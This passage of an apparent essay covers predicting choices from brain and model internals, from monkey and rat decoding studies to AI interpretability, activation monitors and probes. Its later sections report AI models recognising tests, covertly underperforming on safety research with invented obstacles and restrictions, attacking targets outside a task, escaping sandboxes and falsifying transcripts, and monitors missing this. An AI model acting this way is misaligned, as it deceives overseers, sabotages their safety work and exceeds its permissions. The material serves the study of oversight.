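| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Signal, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
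| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This match was only a correlation until Elizabeth Steinberg and co-authors tested it in 2013. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar, it normally learns little about a light that researchers add later, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. Steinberg's team used rats whose dopamine cells fire in response to laser light, and switched on the laser as the sugar arrived. These rats did learn about the added light, as if the sugar had been better than expected.

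In 2020 Will Dabney and co-authors reported that dopamine cells in mice respond differently to the same reward. Some fire less than usual unless the reward is large, while others fire a burst at nearly any reward. Together the cells could represent the range of likely rewards, whereas a single error signal tracks only the average. Other dopamine cells respond to an animal's movement or position. Huijeong Jeong and co-authors proposed in 2022 that dopamine fits a different learning rule, in which the brain looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. Other researchers defend the original prediction-error account. The disagreement matters for forecasting because the two rules can predict different changes in behaviour after the same experience.

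### Cells that carry the value of an option

An observer can tell from a prediction error whether a value is rising or falling. To predict a choice, the observer also needs the values of the available options. Many neuroscientists look for these in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes.

In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it is indifferent between one drop of the first and three drops of the second, a drop of the first must be worth three times as much to it as a drop of the second. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells that researchers found this way. One group tracks the value of a particular juice on offer, another tracks the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and a third tracks which juice it chose. The first group carries the input to the choice and the other two carry its result,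 so a decoder that relies on those two may be reading a decision the animal has already made.

These cells seem to respond to how much the animal values a reward, and not just to the reward's physical properties. According to the review *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), cells that respond to an odour associated with a juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. People show similar signals. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes stated how much they valued snacks, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and many other parts of the brain rose with the stated value. Some sites also reflected the value of snacks the patient had seen earlier, so an observer may need to know what the patient saw recently to interpret a reading.

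A softmax chooser picks between two options based on the difference in their values, and some cells seem to compute this difference. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a reward. When the second picture appeared, many cells signalled how much better or worse its reward was than the first one.

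### What innate reward leaves open

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines Steven Byrnes's theory of what supplies the reward that these values predict. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, makes up more than 90% of the brain and acquires its content from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its largely innate circuits treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. The learning subsystem gradually learns to predict these evaluations, so a plan can seem attractive or unattractive before the animal carries it out.

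In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, although they had never tasted salt while short of it. A simple value function would have stored a bad value for the lever and kept it until new experience corrected it. Byrnes's explanation is that the learned part of the brain predicts a salty taste, and the innate part assigns that taste a value based on what the body currently needs.

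Someone who understood only a rat's innate circuits could predict that it will want salt when starved of it, but not that it will approach a lever, which depends on what the rat has learned. They could predict much less about a person from the innate circuits alone. Byrnes argues that the learning subsystem attaches value to whatever concepts it credits with a reward, and that the brain makes no deep distinction between things wanted for their own sake and things wanted as a means. If so, knowing the innate circuits would allow broad predictions, such as that most people will avoid pain, but would not reveal a particular person's ambitions. This synthesis is plausible but not settled, and some neuroscientists think that evolution specifies much more of the cortex than Byrnes believes.

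### Reading a deliberation as it happens

Averages over hundreds of trials can show what a value cell does, but they hide what an animal is considering during a single choice. In a review of decoding methods, Wallis explains that this is hard to recover because researchers need examples with known answers to train a decoder, and nobody knows from moment to moment which option a monkey is considering.

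Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, trained a decoder on trials with only one picture, when the monkey had nothing else to evaluate. On trials with two pictures, the decoder showed activity switching back and forth between states that matched the value of each picture. The pattern of switching predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or vacillate, which is easier to predict than which picture it will choose.

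Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, predicted the choice itself. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and then reached towards a target to report the direction. Electrode arrays with 192 channels recorded from two areas that prepare and control arm movements. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder converted the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity into a decision variable, d. Its sign indicated the predicted choice and its size gave the confidence, according to

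P(predicted choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|))

A value of 1 therefore means a 73% chance and a value of 3 means 95%. The decoder began to predict choices about 250 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and after the longest viewing times it was right 99% of the time for one monkey and 98% for the other. In an account from Stanford, Diogo Peixoto recalled watching only the decoder's trace and calling out choices to a colleague seconds before the monkey moved. Peixoto estimated that 80% to 90% of these calls were right.

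The decision variable often swung widely during a single trial, which could have been noise in the recording. To test this, Peixoto and colleagues had the computer remove the dots as soon as the variable reached a chosen level, which forced the monkey to answer at that moment. The frequency of each choice differed from the formula's prediction by less than two percentage points on average. The most recent 100 milliseconds of activity predicted the choice more accurately than older activity, so the swings reflected real changes in the monkey's leaning.

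The experiment also includes a baseline that many early decision probes on language models lack. A predictor given only the motion of the dots got 74.5% of choices right for one monkey and 71.5% for the other. Adding the average decision variable for dots of that strength at that time improved accuracy by two or three percentage points, and adding the actual reading from the trial improved it by more than ten further points. The gain was especially large when the motion was weak and gave the monkey little evidence. The recording in this experiment therefore contained information about the choice that the stimulus didn't.

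In a second experiment, the computer stopped the trial when the variable changed sign and kept its new sign, which suggested that the monkey had changed its mind. The computer detected 2,712 of these reversals. They were more common with weak motion and early in a trial, and they were more likely to correct an error than to cause one, as the researchers expected from earlier studies of changes of mind. The decoder was less well calibrated in this experiment. For one monkey, the average error in the predicted probability rose to 9.3 percentage points, apparently because the monkey's choices also depended on how the variable had reached its current level.

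The last experiment added a faint 200-millisecond pulse of extra motion. The pulse nudged choices in its direction, but less so when the decision variable was already large or the trial had gone on for long, which is also when choices were easier to predict. The monkey seems to commit to an answer once the variable reaches some bound, and the bound seems to fall as time passes.

These are some of the best forecasts of individual choices from any brain. But they come from two extensively trained animals choosing between two answers, and from recordings in brain areas close to motor output. Most lead times were a fraction of a second. Peixoto and colleagues describe the variable as a proxy, drawn from relatively few cells in one region.

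### Possible paths in a rat's hippocampus

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s named this behaviour vicarious trial and error because the rat seemed to be trying out each path in its head (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*). Place cells in the hippocampus let researchers look for those imagined trials. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of the maze, so researchers can estimate the rat's position from the cells that are active.

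Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that this estimate briefly ran ahead of the rat at a decision point, first down one path and then down the other. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, later reported that activity could alternate between representing two upcoming paths about eight times per second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rat approached the fork but didn't appear to control the choice directly. The path represented last or most often may therefore not be the one the rat takes.

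In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) tested whether brief sweeps of brain activity predict which way a rat will turn. Nine rats learned to run up the central arm of a W-shaped maze and turn into whichever side arm they hadn't visited last. The researchers recorded about 44 place cells and 30 prefrontal cells at a time. Hippocampal sweeps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds didn't predict the turn, because before the fork they represented the chosen and rejected paths about equally often. Similar sweeps in the prefrontal cortex favoured the path the rat was about to take and predicted its choice well above chance.

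When Tang and colleagues decoded the hippocampal cells' slower activity, which unfolds over the whole run of about eight seconds, it too predicted the turn from the central arm. Decoding the same cells can therefore give a good forecast or none, depending on the timescale of the activity used.

Knowing the rule of the task would also help a forecaster. By the end of training the rats turned correctly about 81% of the time, so always predicting the side arm opposite the last one visited would be right just as often. The recordings are most useful on the trials where the rats made mistakes. Before a mistake, a rat's prefrontal sweeps still indicated the arm it chose. Activity before the run began also helped predict mistakes. When a rat paused at the reward well, its hippocampus and prefrontal cortex briefly replayed paths together, and the strength of this replay for each path predicted better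 than chance whether the next turn would be correct.

Three studies in 2026 help explain what the sweeps represent. *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they scan left and right by default but turn towards a goal when the animal is pursuing one. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues had rats chase food on a string. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did. In another of the studies, raised platforms blocked the direct route through a maze, but the rat's sweeps kept pointing at the goal. An observer could have identified this rat's goal from its sweeps and still mispredicted its next step.

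### Choice signals across the whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded from as much of the mouse brain as it could, whereas most studies record from one or two areas that the researchers already suspect are involved. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 600,000 neurons in 279 areas, from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse saw a striped patch on one side of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. Some patches were faint or invisible. For long stretches of trials, the patch was more likely to appear on one side, so a mouse could do better by learning which side was currently more likely.

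Signals about the patch appeared briefly in visual areas, then spread to regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity ramped up and also reflected the coming choice. Activity related to the impending movement appeared almost everywhere. A companion study by Charles Findling and co-authors found that signals of the mouse's expectation about the favoured side were also widespread, even in areas that carry out the earliest stages of visual processing.

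Because the signal is nearly everywhere, the choice can be predicted from many different areas, but the mechanism is harder to find, since the signal doesn't identify the cells that produce the choice. *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* (2025) set out to predict choices in this task from activity during the response phase, when a decoder may already be picking up the start of the movement. A clearly visible patch also makes the right answer obvious to any observer, so faint and invisible patches provide a much better test.

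### Changing choices by stimulation

Stimulation can show which of these signals affect a choice. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed weak currents into a part of the monkey visual cortex where neighbouring cells respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. The monkeys had to judge which way dots were moving. In roughly half of 62 experiments, the current made them report the cells' direction more often, though strong motion in the opposite direction could still outweigh the current's effect.

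Stimulating the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, shifts choices in a way that closely fits the softmax rule. Lung-Hao Tai and co-authors showed in 2012 that activating one type of striatal cell on one side of a mouse's brain made it choose the opposite side more often, while activating another type had the reverse effect. The shift depended on which choices had recently been rewarded, and the stimulation seemed to add a fixed amount to the value of one action. Such an addition changes the probability of a choice more when the animal has no strong preference. Suppose stimulation adds 1 to the log odds of going left. A mouse that would otherwise go left half the time will now go left 73% of the time, but one that would go left 2% of the time will do so only 5% of the time.

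Changing the value of just one option is harder in the orbitofrontal cortex, because cells for different options are mixed together and a current excites them all. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and co-authors found a way to predict the result. A weak current raised the value of both juices on offer, but it had a larger effect on the juice whose value had varied more widely during the session, so choices shifted towards that juice. A strong current only made choices more erratic. In Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, the study's senior researcher, says he thinks the same circuit probably underlies decisions about careers and marriage. The experiments are good evidence for choices between juices, but nobody has shown that stimulation can predictably shift such considered decisions.

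Dopamine stimulation changes behaviour mostly by teaching. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate the pathway that carries dopamine fibres, and Sanjiv Talwar and co-authors used this in 2002 to steer rats by remote control. They stimulated the brain area for the left or right whiskers to tell a rat to turn, then stimulated the dopamine pathway as a reward when it obeyed. Operators guided the animals over ladders and through rubble from up to 500 metres away. This required almost no ability to read the rat's own plans, because the operators had given it a new reason to turn, much as a trainer would with food.

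A signal that predicts a choice may not be needed to make it. Cells in one part of the parietal cortex fire at an increasing rate as a monkey judges which way dots are moving, and researchers had long treated this activity as a prime example of a decision forming. When Leor Katz and colleagues silenced this area in 2016, the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before. Silencing the visual area that registers motion made them much worse. The parietal activity might be a by-product, or other areas might take over when the parietal area is silenced.

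### Free choices in people

The best-known attempt to find a decision in the human brain is Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment. Participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, and reported where the clock hand had been when they first felt the urge. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, they felt the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow electrical change, the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain begins the movement before the person consciously decides to make it.

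*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants had already agreed to move, so only the timing was undecided. The experiment also didn't forecast anything, because Libet averaged many recordings aligned to the moment of movement. Such an average can't show how often the same signal appears when no movement follows.

Chun Siong Soon and co-authors went further in 2008 by predicting what people would do. Participants lay in a scanner and pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they liked. Seven to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding, activity patterns in the frontal cortex and another region carried information about which button they would press, according to *Free will debates* (2010). The predictions were only about 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

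A forecast this weak is possible even if the person hasn't decided yet. The activity might reflect a slight leaning that often changes before the decision. People are also bad at behaving randomly. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a classifier given only a person's previous button presses can predict the next one about as well as a classifier given the brain scans. The scanner might therefore have detected traces of earlier presses. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), but a sharper image of the same activity doesn't by itself rule out this explanation.

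Recordings from inside the brain predict decisions much more accurately, but over a shorter time. Itzhak Fried and co-authors (2011) studied epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes who performed a version of Libet's task. Using the activity of 256 neurons in an area involved in planning movement, the researchers could detect an impending decision with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the moment when patients said they became aware of it.

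### Drifting noise and the readiness potential

Aaron Schurger and co-authors proposed in 2012 that the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision at all. In their model, brain activity x drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short interval Δt it changes by

(I − kx)Δt + random noise

The constant I is a weak push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to the task, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, just below the threshold. The exact moment of the movement therefore depends on a chance fluctuation.

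If researchers line up many such runs by the moment of crossing and average them, the average rises smoothly towards the threshold, because they selected only stretches that end there. Similarly, the average price of many shares over the weeks before each hits a record high would climb steadily, even if every daily change were random. On this account, nothing special happens when the average begins to rise, and the commitment to move comes only near the end, close to when people report it.

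Schurger's team tested the idea by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to move as fast as possible after each one. If activity drifts all the time, some clicks should come when it is already close to the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The fastest responses did follow a slow change in the same direction as the readiness potential, although nobody could have prepared for the clicks.

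The meaning of the readiness potential is still contested, according to *Probing for intentions* (2025), which found that the early part of the signal doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) treats the signal as an artefact of averaging and notes that about a third of individual trials show a shift in the opposite direction, but *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (2026) still interprets it as preparation for movement. Both could be partly right, since the last stretch before a movement may involve real preparation whatever causes the early rise. But the early rise is no longer good evidence that the brain has made an unconscious decision. Schurger's model is less relevant to Soon's result, because it explains when people move and not which hand they use.

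Matthias Schultze-Kraft and co-authors (2016) used the readiness potential to predict movements as people made them. People pressed a pedal at a time of their choosing while a computer monitored their brain activity for the signal and turned on a red light when it predicted a press. They had to stop if they saw the light. They could usually cancel the movement if the light came more than about 200 milliseconds before it began, but after that it was too late. The early signal therefore doesn't commit a person to moving, and warning people of a predicted movement can make the prediction false by leading them to cancel it.

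Libet had hoped that such a veto would leave room for conscious free will. *There Is No Free Won't* (2013) found that decisions to hold back can also depend on the state of the brain just beforehand. We should expect this if decisions have physical precursors. It doesn't show that deliberation has no effect on decisions, and none of these experiments gave people anything to deliberate about. People had no reason to prefer one moment or one hand over another, so small fluctuations in brain activity could determine what they did.

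### Neuroscience on a known machine

Nobody has a complete account of a brain to check an explanation against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They could record every transistor at every moment and repeat any experiment exactly.

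They then removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong from starting but left the other two games working. Each of these transistors performs some simple step, such as part of an addition, that Donkey Kong happens to need at a critical point. From this experiment, a researcher could correctly predict what will happen if someone damages the same transistor again, but might wrongly conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong. Other transistors appeared tuned to the brightness of the screen, as visual cells are, although they had no special role in producing the picture.

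Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods reveal interesting structure but don't lead to a satisfying explanation of how the chip works, and that collecting more data would not fix this. But a chip is arguably a poor model of a brain. The program it runs explains much of its behaviour, and brains have many cells doing similar jobs and usually survive the loss of one. A good experimenter would also run simpler programs than the three games. Programs that only add or only compare numbers would make the adding circuit much easier to find, just as Rich and Wallis's single-picture trials made it possible to interpret the two-picture trials.

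This reply is reasonable, and it limits how far the result applies to careful experiments on brains. But the result still counts against the hope that complete recordings alone will explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist will have for a long time, and their simulation could already predict every frame of every game.

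## Prediction from internals in systems in use

Developers of large language models can record every activation, just as Jonas and Kording could record every transistor. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to turn such recordings into a full account of how a model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this proved difficult and that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

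Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes some of the disappointments behind this shift. Teams that broke the same model into features got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

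Some researchers are more hopeful. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this guarantees a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with another. This is a serious objection for anyone forecasting a model's choices, since the forecast could fail on a combination of neurons that nobody examined.

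### Turning activations into text

The translation method that Anthropic has described in most detail is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations of one layer at one token and writes a short description. The second copy receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate, which the researchers measure as

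fraction of variance explained = 1 − average squared error / variance of the activations

Always guessing the average activations would score 0 and perfect recovery would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still lose 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations.

A description can get a good score without being true. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries of text and then penalising the writer for drifting too far, but many descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more trustworthy than details, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

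Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit to test whether the descriptions are related to the model's choices. At the line break, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them, at the line break only. With enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

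The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. It is still a cleaner test of an early plan than Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering of tool calls, because the researchers changed the activations at only one moment.

### What audits before release found

Anthropic used the same method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess an English prompt's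 original language.

Anyone who read the replies could see the unwanted behaviour, so the internals helped to explain it rather than discover it. They might also have helped to forecast it. In five transcripts where the model switched languages, the descriptions referred to the new language well before the model wrote any of it. But the researchers had picked only transcripts with a switch, so, as with Libet's averaged recordings, the results can't show how often the same signal appears and nothing follows.

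The audit also found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail the engineer, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions indicated recognition of a test at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, although the model almost never mentioned it in most of them.

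Nobody can check such a reading against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it varied as expected. They found that signs of test recognition were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This supports the reading, but the copy that writes the descriptions, like any powerful probe, might work out for itself that a scenario is a test even if the audited model hadn't.

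If the reading is right, we would naturally expect the model to behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, and some evidence supports this. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda discusses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, and misbehaviour became more common in some tests. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research got a similar result by editing models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and fewer when they added them.

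But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports the opposite pattern for models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The difference seems to be partly due to what a model takes a test to be measuring. So if auditors find that a model recognises tests, they have reason to doubt that the results will carry over to production, but they don't know whether to expect better or worse behaviour there.

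Anthropic's researchers audited a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found unwritten reasoning about grading in transcripts from training. Detecting such reasoning could help a forecaster, since beliefs about a grader changed o3's choices. In a simplified setting, the researchers also edited a description to change which responses Opus 4.6 treated as likely to be rewarded. They present these results as case studies, which don't measure how often such readings lead to correct forecasts.

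There is better evidence that the method helps people investigate models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to automated investigators studying a model that Marks and co-authors had built with a hidden objective. These investigators found the root cause more often than investigators without the method, and they could do so without the training data.

Tests of behaviour alone also continue to produce useful findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks to see whether it would attack targets outside its assigned task. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before it went beyond them, so even perfect information about what it knew would have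 predicted its actions poorly. Telling it that anything not listed was off limits substantially reduced the attacks.

### Probes on live traffic

Describing each activation in words takes far more computation than running a probe, which needs only a few extra multiplications because the model has already produced the activations. Developers can therefore run probes on every conversation. In 2026, János Kramár and co-authors at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs failed on long ones, which was a serious flaw because Gemini's users paste in whole documents and code bases. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other unfamiliar inputs. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy for the amount of computation used. Google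 has since deployed probes of this kind.

Hoagy Cunningham and co-authors at Anthropic also combined probes with classifiers that read text. Their system refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic, so at most 0.05% of requests were wrongly refused. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed, and it isn't the error rate of the probes, because it covers the whole system.

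Both systems detect requests for dangerous help in a conversation. This is easier than forecasting what the model will choose to do, which Kortukov and colleagues tried to do with probes. Nobody has published comparable figures from live traffic for such forecasts.

Even a good probe would be hard to use for forecasting rare behaviour, because most of its flags could be false. Suppose a model secretly withholds effort in 0.25% of requests, and a probe detects 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. In 100,000 requests, the probe would detect 225 of the 250 real cases and raise about 998 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. If unfamiliar inputs increased the false alarm rate to 5%, only about one flag in 23 would be correct.

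### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

The rate of 0.25% comes from a real case that OpenAI described in its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety and alignment research had noticed it adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the report at length. A Chinese news account, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives further figures and dates the first sign of the problem to 20 August.

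OpenAI then built a controlled test from pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same under both.

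The written reasoning rarely contained a decision to do less. OpenAI measured the gap again after leaving out more and more of the runs:

| Runs left out | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs with even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

So the text did contain a faint clue. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because leaving out those runs may also have removed the tasks Astra was most likely to do badly for some other reason. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's suspicion of excessive caution. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research or hide abilities, but it couldn't rule out motives Astra never wrote down.

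Monitoring for ethical doubt would have been an imprecise remedy. In everyday use by employees, Astra expressed such doubt on 7.9% of safety-related requests and explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user on 0.25%. A monitor that flagged every doubt would raise about 30 alarms for each such decision, although some of the other alarms might catch poor work that Astra never admitted to.

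OpenAI found a change to the weights that controlled the behaviour, but did not learn why the behaviour had arisen. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the graders used in that training tended, in certain tests, to favour covert underperformance over open refusal or a complete job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that it was responsible. A dataset from another stage of training made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted this dataset's weight changes from the finished model, the gap disappeared and Astra did more of the safety work. However, further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

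### What the monitors read

The monitors that mostly missed this behaviour read text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes them as covering everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. The overview appeared on 3 September, two weeks after the first sign of the problem. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well misbehave less in ways the monitors recognise, but the flag count leaves out misbehaviour they don't recognise.

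Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed OpenAI's instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond written reasoning, and Financial Express reports that the company is investigating monitors that read activations. Lindsey says Anthropic is working on such monitors for a similar reason, as Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. How well these monitors will work is still unclear, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

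Text monitors can still be very useful when they are running. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running at the time. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigation also relied on text. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed more.

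METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", and the main model was no longer available to query. Nobody is known to have tried reading activations, so the incident isn't evidence that the method fails. Henry also acknowledges that the tools might not have worked, since Google DeepMind's team had written that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complex environments.

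### An outside review

Almost everything known about the internals of released models comes from the companies that sell them, and those companies choose what to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one of the few outside checks on what conclusions such evidence can support. In the Risk Report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic also disclosed that a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, so even a sound monitoring method can fail because of how a company runs it.

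In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

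The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so the reviewers couldn't run probes or repeat an audit themselves. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, though METR says that it removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. For an earlier assessment in March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had supplied other materials along with an unredacted report.

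The reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need to show that its models' internals or behaviour rule out dangerous choices, the part of the case METR found least convincing.
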